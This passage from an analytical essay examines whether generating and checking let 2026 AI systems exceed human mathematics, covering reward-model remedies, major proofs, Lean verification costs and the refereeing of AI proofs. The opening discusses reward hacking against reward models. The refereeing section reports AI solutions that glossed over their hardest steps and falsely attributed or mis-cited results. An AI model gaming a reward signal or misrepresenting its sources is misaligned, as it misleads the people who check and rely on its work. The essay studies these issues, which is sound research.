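Other remedies change the score itself. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Where the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike the reward model's training data, so the system lowers the answer's score. With this correction, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as the number of samples grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several more approaches, including averaging over multiple reward models, and describes their success as varied.

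Tree searches need such protection too, because they compare scores at every step. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that most search algorithms, including Monte Carlo tree search, assume that the score is exact. The backtracking algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues allows for inexact scores, but only when scoring partial work.

These remedies have a serious drawback when the goal is to beat the best human performance. An answer better than anything people have produced is likely to be unusual, and a system that marks down unusual answers will mark it down too. Making a one-in-a-million answer nearly certain takes a KL divergence of about 14 by any method, and the best-of-n measurements by Gao and colleagues stopped at about 10. A search for a tighter packing or a formal proof can go that far because its score stays as accurate on strange candidates as on ordinary ones. But a reward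 model trained on comparisons of ordinary answers has had very few examples of the kind it would need to identify.

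## Mathematical results beyond the human record

Mathematics is the best place to test whether generating and checking can beat the human frontier. Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, so it is clear when a result goes beyond the record, and Lean can check the proof. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, including two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The premises of supply, recognition and budget must all have held for those problems, but it is less clear which part of the process was responsible for the results.

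### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is the closest match to the simplest form of the argument. It receives a Lean file that states an open problem, and it may edit only marked parts of the file. *h1* (2026), a paper on a competing prover, explains that AlphaProof Nexus writes proof code in some of these parts and fills in values in others, such as whether the conjecture is true or false. This restriction prevents it from rewording the problem to make it easier. Lean then accepts or rejects the proof.

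*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI system attempted 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős and solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns, and answered a 15-year-old question in algebraic geometry. Computation cost a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. If each attempt cost $300, the total, including failures, was nearly $12,000 per solution.

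People contributed mostly before and after the search. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open collection of problems, had already translated the problems from ordinary prose into Lean. According to Aarhus University, the system then worked alone for hours or days. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi helped write readable versions of its proofs.

### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company regularly tries its models on open research problems during development, and that it found the May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture while evaluating an unreleased model. The model produced an infinite family of point sets in which the number of unit distances grows like n^(1+δ), where n is the number of points and δ is a fixed positive number. Erdős had conjectured that no such δ exists.

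Mathematicians checked and simplified this proof. One of them, Will Sawin, then showed that the exponent can be about 1.014 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The best known upper bound is still n^(4/3), so most of the problem remains open even though the model's proof settled the conjecture.

The problem had already attracted attention. *A Discovery by Accident?* reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main database of Erdős problems, had put it on a top-ten list a month earlier. Bloom wanted to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were trivial puzzles that nobody had seriously tried.

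A second system later took nearly the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the conjecture without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next, and it produced a 22-page draft based on the same central idea from number theory. This suggests that the idea was not a fluke of one model. But the researchers chose a problem they already knew a model could solve, so the run provides little evidence about open problems in general.

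### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem about them asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official problem allows.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a fairly full account of the search, which began on 1 September after staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Staff set groups of AI agents to work on all the open problems. The Navier–Stokes problem has four official versions, and staff gave different versions to different groups. Two versions require a proof that flows stay smooth, and two require a proof of a breakdown.

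Staff also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), and proved that such a fluid can break down with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine their most useful insights into new prompts. The group that succeeded had received one of these prompts and had about 10,000 agents running at once.

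It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million novels. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalised the proof in 17 hours, and Lean accepted it. The formal statement came from the Formal Conjectures collection with only technical adjustments, so OpenAI had not written a convenient version of the problem.

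The most important human contribution came years earlier, when Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked out how to make a fluid break down by adding together an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. Their method needed an outside force, and the one they used was not smooth enough for the official problem. According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference. OpenAI's agents closed the remaining gap. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

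Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were following the same approach with several AI models, and had already used it to prove a breakdown for the Euler equations with a smooth force. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about them. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before it was released, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products helped improve its models. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November the two announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

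### One prompt and 4,000 problems

Other results took far less computation. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions or major advances on ten problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade. According to OpenAI, an internal version of its next model generated the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, interprets this as the cost per problem and notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success.

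*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the October release four days after it came out. This release did include the number of problems attempted. OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems posed.

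The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost between about $1,100 and $11,000, including the failures.

Checking was less complete than in the earlier cases, as only 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals among 372 results is a low rate, especially since the model could have produced convincing but wrong proofs for thousands of other problems. However, the true number of errors was probably higher, because few people can have read many of the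 papers closely in four days.

Some of the results also depend on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is the question of whether an algorithm can determine, for any equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page proof that no such algorithm exists relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote. A mistake in either would leave the proof incomplete, even if its own steps were all correct.

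### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. These zeros all lie within a strip, and the hypothesis places them exactly on its centre line. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Earlier proofs had excluded only a sliver at each edge that keeps narrowing along the strip.

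On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints part of Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had noticed two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there Claude increasingly took the lead. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem. That argument relies heavily on a quantity called multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it by chaining together operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain whose length grows with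 the square root of the number of terms in the sum they were studying. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and describes tens of similar surprises.

Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI result of 6 October that used a Stepanov-style argument, and ends on 16 November. The proof took about six weeks and built on another company's AI-generated mathematics. The account describes a long collaboration between an expert and a model, which is very different from giving a model the same prompt 4,000 times.

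### How much did wide sampling contribute?

One explanation for these results, in line with the original argument, is that the systems made a huge number of attempts and a reliable check picked out the rare successes. This explanation fits AlphaProof Nexus well but the October release poorly. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all of the October results came from a single agent and a single prompt.

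The model produced 372 results on 4,000 problems. If it ran once on each problem, its average chance of success was about 9 percent, or about 4 percent counting only results with complete Lean proofs. A 1 in 1,000 chance would have produced about four results. If OpenAI ran the prompt ten times on each problem, the average chance per run would be lower, but still far above one in a million. Many of these problems therefore did not require massive sampling to solve.

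A single run can still contain a lot of search. If a failed idea takes 5,000 tokens to write out, a run of 1 to 20 million tokens has room for 200 to 4,000 of them, and each failure can inform the next idea. OpenAI also searched widely across problems. It did not need to solve any particular one, and about nine in ten attempts led to nothing it published.

Harder problems did need more computation. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result. The 10,000 agents shared partial results, and staff merged the best insights of different groups, so the process was closer to a very large research team building on partial work than to 10,000 independent samples. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt used for that proof in July 2026 also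 told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel, partly because agents that communicate can catch one another's false proofs.

Lean also had a smaller role than the simple argument suggests. AlphaProof Nexus submits its attempts to Lean during the search, but in OpenAI's accounts of the August results and of Navier–Stokes, formalisation came after the system had found an argument. Lean confirmed the finished proof, so the agents must have had another way to decide which of their many ideas to keep. They could run code to help with calculations, but for the reasoning they probably relied mostly on their own judgement and that of other agents. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia likewise generates, checks and corrects its own solutions, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The results are therefore strong evidence that models can now judge mathematical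 arguments well, at least at this level, and weaker evidence about what a perfect verifier can do for a generator with poor judgement.

### A better generator

The second explanation is that training on checked answers had already made the generators very good, so that they needed far fewer attempts. The best evidence comes from *OEIS Open* (2026), which gave general-purpose language models the same 492 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted:

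| System | Conjectures settled |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |

Each language model had one run and could spend at most $50 on each conjecture, and the cost was similar to that of AlphaProof Nexus. The best model settled about 148 conjectures, while AlphaProof Nexus settled 44. Even if the model had copied all 44 earlier proofs, it would still have settled more than a hundred other conjectures. A general model with a simple setup did much better than a specialised system for about the same money, which is hard to explain if the amount of sampling matters most. On a smaller set of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 percent.

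The August results support the same conclusion. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced roughly half of them within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a commentator who notes that two public models had also proved one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, in ordinary chat windows. These reproductions came after OpenAI's announcement, and a problem is easier to solve when someone has already identified it as solvable. Still, they suggest that several models could reach these results but nobody had yet asked them to.

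The Navier–Stokes effort gained a better generator partway through, because the model was still in training and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version when one became available. OpenAI had also been using reinforcement learning for some time to improve its models' mathematics. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three OpenAI researchers attribute their model's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad to general-purpose techniques of this kind.

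But none of this isolates the effect of training on checked answers. Newer models may also be larger, or have learned from more and better text, and any of these changes could raise the chance of success. To separate these effects, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learned from checked answers, then give both the same open problems.

### What the models knew and what people told them

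A third explanation is that most of the credit belongs to people, who wrote the literature the models had absorbed and directed the models' work. Navier–Stokes is the strongest example. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had supplied a strategy that few others were pursuing, and OpenAI's staff decided when to concentrate on the problem, what to show the agents, and how to combine their findings. The Riemann proof also began with a mathematician who had spotted a promising analogy and knew how to develop it.

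Nobody ran the searches without these contributions, so their importance is hard to judge. OpenAI's agents might have found the force-based strategy unaided, since the force appears in the official problem and staff had assigned groups to the versions that allow it. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included the earlier papers. Without those papers, the search would presumably have taken much longer.

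Human direction seems to have mattered less in October. When one agent gets one prompt, an expert has little chance to correct a wrong turn, and a prompt that works on hundreds of problems can't contain many hints about any one of them. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check the rest for hints. Leech and colleagues also point out that the result on the zeta function's zeros, one of the most important in the release, did not come from the standard procedure.

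Knowledge of the literature must have mattered for all of these proofs, since they use earlier theorems. But people had access to the same literature, and for most of these problems they had had it for years. Besides having broad knowledge, a model can use millions of tokens on an approach that an expert would consider a waste of time. Scientific American describes perceived difficulty as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because people avoid problems with a reputation for being hard. An expert quoted in the article expects language models to keep finding "easy" solutions to supposedly "hard" problems.

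The importance of each of the three explanations probably varies by result. A better generator seems to account for most of the October results, because they involved little human direction and not much sampling per problem. For Navier–Stokes, a large search and human direction were both important, although the same effort with a model from 2024 would almost certainly have failed. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's guidance and Claude's technical ability seem to have mattered more than the number of attempts.

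### The recombination objection

Some mathematicians accept that the proofs are correct but doubt that they contain much that is new. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Bloom calls the result surprising and impressive but suspects that some people in the field will be disappointed by how little they learn from it. A proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools or revealed some hidden structure, but the disproof did neither.

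A similar complaint applies to the October result on the zeta function. Leech and colleagues quote a commentator who called its originality "nothing much". The zeta function paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes.

One reply to this objection is that the argument from the gap is only about beating the best human result, and a correct proof of an open problem does this whether or not its ingredients are new. That is enough to defend the argument, but it doesn't answer Bloom's question of what mathematicians can learn from the proof.

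A better reply is that a combination can be very hard to find and can teach people a lot. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the zeta result one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). If experts could not imagine such a result, it is a weak criticism that they recognised its ingredients afterwards. The unit distance disproof was also more fruitful than it first appeared. OpenAI lists five later papers it inspired, in geometry, combinatorics and the theory of computation. One of them, co-written by Bloom, disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, another well-known problem that Erdős helped to pose.

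Some results also suggest more than routine combination. Earlier attempts on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions had stalled because nobody could find a suitable way to pick out the whole numbers from the fractions, and the model found a proof that doesn't need one. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain in the Riemann proof surprised a specialist who had been thinking about the problem since childhood. A critic could still call both new arrangements of known ideas, but the same is true of most human proofs, so the objection is hard to test unless critics specify in advance what would count as new.

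A more testable version holds that AI succeeds only on certain kinds of problem, such as those that a single clever example can settle. The unit distance and Navier–Stokes results both fit, since each constructs an object that many people had thought impossible. But only 78 of the 372 October results (21 percent) were counterexamples, and most of the others proved or disproved general statements by other means. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to reconcile with this view, because people had named the problem in advance as a test of advanced AI. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that one could previously suspect AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that this suspicion doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters expected one in about 2035.

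None of the results described here created a new branch of mathematics or a concept that reorganised an old one. A list of open problems is a poor way to look for such advances. A conjecture specifies exactly what a proof must establish, but nobody can write a requirement in Lean that a definition turn out to be fruitful.

### Are these still imitators?

Developers trained the systems of 2026 on answers that passed checks as well as on human work, so these systems are not the pure imitators of the original puzzle. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's earlier prover, first learned to imitate human proofs and then trained on those of its own proofs that Lean had accepted. After enough of this training, a model's outputs may no longer resemble what people would write, and it may be far more likely than a pure imitator to reach a new result.

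How much this matters depends on the version of the argument. In the broad version, a system can start from human text and exceed the best human performance by generating answers and checking them, whether the checking happens during training or afterwards. The mathematical results strongly support this version. Training on answers that pass the check is one way to exploit the gap, so a generator that improved through such training counts in the argument's favor.

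The narrow version of the claim is that a model with a human-like prior can outperform every human without further training, by sampling with a good verifier. The results provide little evidence about this, because the generator that averaged a 9 percent success rate on open problems is already well beyond a typical mathematician. Its success rate can't show what a pure imitator would achieve with more sampling.

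A direct test would be to take a model trained only to predict text from before May 2026, let it attempt the unit distance problem as many times as the budget allowed, and have Lean check every attempt. A success would be very informative, but a failure would be much less so, because the budget might have been too small. If the model's chance of success were one in a billion per attempt, and each attempt with its check cost ten cents, a success would cost about $100 million on average. A laboratory that stopped after spending $1 million would have had only a 1 percent chance of seeing one.

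## The cost of checking as problems get harder

Harder problems take more work to solve, so whether the generation-verification gap widens with difficulty depends on how quickly the work of checking grows. Formal proofs are the favourable case, because the time needed to check one depends on its length, not on how long it took to find.

### Seventeen million lines in a few minutes

Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but computers checked the proof by Alpöge and Claude in minutes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the complete proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, using 80 processor threads (streams of computation that run in parallel). Another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. On a single thread, the first check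 would have taken about 37 hours and the second about three and a half. That much computing costs a few dollars at most at ordinary cloud prices. A person reading one line of the proof per second without a break would need 200 days.

These times don't include producing the 62-gigabyte file that the checkers read, which requires compiling all 175,187 parts of the code. Even con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks each step, runs on a single thread and hadn't finished when Sutherland recorded the other results. It later accepted the proof too.

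The proof was also far longer than necessary. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that a rewritten version appeared five days after the release with 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many as the original. The first proof a machine finds can therefore need far more checking than the theorem requires.

### What people still had to confirm

The day after the release, the Lean community certified the proof using four criteria. They came from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met each one:

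1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one. Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. A separate formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, shows that two of these checkers (con-leche and con-ron) never accept a false proof.

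Computers can do the last three, but the first needs a person. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a hard theorem easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

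For the Riemann hypothesis, a person has to read about twenty lines of text. In words, the main statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time to find out what each is for. The statement is false without the condition on negative even numbers, since ζ(−2) = 0. The other condition excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean has a value everywhere, though, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. An early version of the statement lacked this condition, and it would have been trivially false if that arbitrary value had been 0.

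Other statements are much harder to read. At the time of Buzzard's post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for roughly 290 theorems. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

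Better software can't entirely remove the need for a person to read a formal statement and judge whether it means what they intended. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes a "grounding regress". A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question, and that version then has to be checked against the informal question too.

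Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. Hansen also argues that OpenAI's formal proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its published prose proof. This is a good reason not to treat a Lean certificate as a check on the accompanying paper. But the formal proof establishes the formal statement, so anyone who has confirmed that this statement expresses the intended theorem doesn't need the prose proof to match. Experts may be able to translate that one statement correctly even if faithful translation is not possible for every text.

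### The price of a formal proof

Before a proof checker can run, someone has to write the proof in a formal language. This used to take far more work than most mathematicians were willing to do. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof had about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation, and after years of work the referees were reportedly only "99% certain" of it. Hales then led a project to formalise it, which finished in 2014. He estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) that the formalisation took about 20 work-years.

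AI has since made formalisation much cheaper, although it can still cost more than finding the proof. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates how much computation AI systems used to solve open problems and to formalise solutions in Lean, and converts it to dollars:

| Work | Problems with data | Average cost | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | 9 | $110 | $7 to $330 |
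| Formalising in Lean | 49 | $940 | $10 to $8,000 |
| Solving Navier–Stokes | 1 | $2.7 million | |

Binder gives the ranges in arithmetic operations, and the dollar figures here assume the same price as the averages, about $4 per 10¹⁸ operations. The estimates cover only the computation spent on successful solutions, not the cost of training the models.

Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain, because AI companies don't publish how much computation they used and only sometimes publish figures that let others infer it. The two averages also come from different sets of problems, so they don't show that formalising a given solution costs eight or nine times as much as finding it. With so few problems, a single one can change an average a lot, and one of the nine accounts for about a third of the average cost of solving. Binder excludes Navier–Stokes from the average as an outlier. Including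 it would raise the average to about $270,000.

If the averages are even roughly right, the usual gap reverses for a single solution, because finding a proof costs less than putting it into a form that Lean can check. Suppose a system writes 100 candidate proofs of one theorem at $110 each. The candidates would cost $11,000 to write and $94,000 to formalise. It makes more sense to formalise only the few that pass a first reading by a model or an expert. This saves money, but a correct proof can be lost if the first reader rejects it.

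Wrong proofs can also take a lot of work to formalise, because nobody knows in advance that the attempt will fail. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a 60-page proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it without finding a mistake and suggested formalising it in Lean. Fukui spent months doing so with AI coding agents. Lean accepted many of the steps, but writing out the last one exposed a claim that the paper had never proved, which left the theorem unproved.

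Most of the work of checking a proof can come from the results it relies on. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that a formal version took 1.2 million lines. The paper could cite a deep theorem that the formal version had to prove, because Lean's library, Mathlib, did not yet include it. The next proof that needs the same theorem can reuse that work. Mathlib already contains nearly 300,000 theorems that anyone can reuse.

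Formalisation becomes worthwhile when a proof is checked repeatedly. If a thousand people want to be sure of a theorem, a $940 formalisation costs 94 cents per person, plus the small cost of running a checker. With a prose proof, each person who doesn't want to rely on others has to read the whole proof. So the first check can take more work than producing the proof, and every later check can take far less.

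This advantage depends on the formal code being fit for reuse. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it hastily would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that the formal proofs AI agents now write are too large for any one person to read and check in full.

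### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

Most mathematics still has no formal version, so people have to check proofs by reading them. The second batch of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, shows unusually clearly what this involves. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They themselves ran four AI systems on the problems, with no human help once a run had begun, and got 39 solutions.

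Thirty experts graded the solutions at a two-day meeting in June 2026. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. Some were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the editors told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anybody reviewing the correction. The editors then combined the reports on each solution into one verdict.

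| System | Solutions graded | Flawless or minor revisions | Average cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | $354 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | $480 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 10 | 5 | $12 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | $101 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, and timeouts corrupted parts of the Momus run. Altogether, 17 solutions passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

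If all thirty referees worked both days of the meeting, they spent about a day and a half of expert time per solution. That time is worth far more than the $12 that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's average solution cost to produce, so for these problems, too, checking an AI's solution cost more than generating it.

How much less work it takes to check a solution than to find one depends on the problem. Two mathematicians worked on Problem 6, about lattices, for four or five months in total, and three referees could confirm two AI solutions to it at the meeting. The people who wrote Problem 7 took only a few hours to find their counterexample, so reading four solutions may have taken about as long as solving the problem. The gap between solving and checking was wider for the problem that had been harder for people, but two problems are too few to establish a trend, and the eight-page limit excluded the long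 proofs that are hardest to referee.

The AI solutions were written in a way that made them harder to check. Referees often found routine steps written out in meticulous detail, while the hardest step was dismissed as a "standard argument" or backed by a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. One solution to Problem 4 quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and falsely attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The fatal mistake in a solution to Problem 5 was a claim that something held everywhere, when the cited result only showed that it held almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

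The referees disagreed most over incomplete proofs. One solution to Problem 8 relied on a supposed fact that isn't in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but they debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. To judge a gap like this, a referee has to do some of the research that the solution left out, so checking starts to take as much work as producing the solution.

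Each of these problems already had a human solution to compare against, which open problems lack. As generators improve, their remaining errors also get subtler, so even though more solutions are right, a referee may need more time to check each one.

### Truths without short proofs

Some true statements have no proof of manageable length. Using a technique of Kurt Gödel's, a logician can write a formal statement S that amounts to "S has no proof with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had a proof that short, S would be false, so no such proof can exist in a sound system, which proves only true statements. S is therefore true, and every proof of it has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof does exist, because one could in principle list every shorter text and confirm that none of them proves S. Gödel also showed that any consistent proof system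 that can do ordinary arithmetic and whose rules a computer can check leaves some true statements with no proof at all.

No general method can calculate in advance how long a theorem's proof might have to be. Suppose a program could take any statement and return an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. We could then find out whether any other program halts by searching every text up to the limit for a proof that it does. If the program halts, a record of its run provides such a proof, so an unsuccessful search would mean that it runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

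Statements like S are artificial, and it isn't clear how often natural problems behave this way. The successes of 2026 provide little evidence about this, because a problem whose shortest proof is astronomically long would have remained unsolved.

Other questions are easy to understand but seem to have no short certificate. In chess generalised to boards of any size, a list of moves is enough to show that a player *could* win, but showing that a move *forces* a win requires a reply to every possible defence. If the opponent has 30 legal moves at each turn, a forced win over ten turns has 30¹⁰ variations, or about 600 trillion. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can play it perfectly. Nobody has proved that it lies outside NP, but if it were in NP, every problem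 solvable in exponential time would have short certificates, which hardly any theorist believes.

A chess program can beat every human player without proving that any particular move was the best one. It only has to win games, which is much easier.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A weak verifier can sometimes check a claim by asking questions, even when the claim has no short certificate. Suppose you are colour-blind and have two balls that look identical to you. A friend says that one is red and the other green. You put the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask your friend whether you swapped them. A friend who can see the difference will always answer correctly. If the balls are the same colour, your friend has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

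Adi Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by several others, that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. These include generalised chess if the rules limit the number of moves in a game to a polynomial in the size of the board.

The main tool is a way to check a huge sum without adding it up. For example, when x and y are each set to 0 or 1, the formula g(x, y) = x + y + xy gives the four values 0, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5. A dishonest prover might claim that the sum is 6.

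1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true answer is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 3x + 1.
2. The verifier puts x = 0 and x = 1 into the prover's formula and adds the results, which have to match the claimed total. The true formula gives 1 + 4 = 5, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 2x + 2, which gives 2 + 4 = 6.
3. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10. The false formula gives 22, so the prover is now committed to the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 22.
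4. This sum has only two terms, so the verifier calculates it directly. It is 10 + 21 = 31, and the lie is exposed.

The lines 3x + 1 and 2x + 2 meet only at x = 1. If the verifier picks x at random from a million numbers, a prover who sends one line in place of the other has at most a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected. With more variables, the verifier repeats the first three steps for each variable and makes a single direct calculation at the end.

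A sum over 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, about 10³⁰, but the verifier needs to ask only 100 questions. If no variable in g is raised to a power above three, and all arithmetic is modulo a prime near 10¹², the verifier accepts a false claim with a probability of at most 3 in 10 billion.

The prover doesn't have to be honest, but it has to be extremely capable. To answer truthfully, it needs the exact value of each partial sum, which can take as much work as adding up all 2¹⁰⁰ terms. A system that chooses chess moves by judgement, as a good human player does, couldn't answer such questions even if its moves were perfect. Later protocols require much less of the prover when the claim is about the output of an ordinary computer program. They can check a long calculation that someone else has run, but not a hunch. The claim also has to be stated in exact mathematical form, so a person still has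 to confirm that it is the right claim.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

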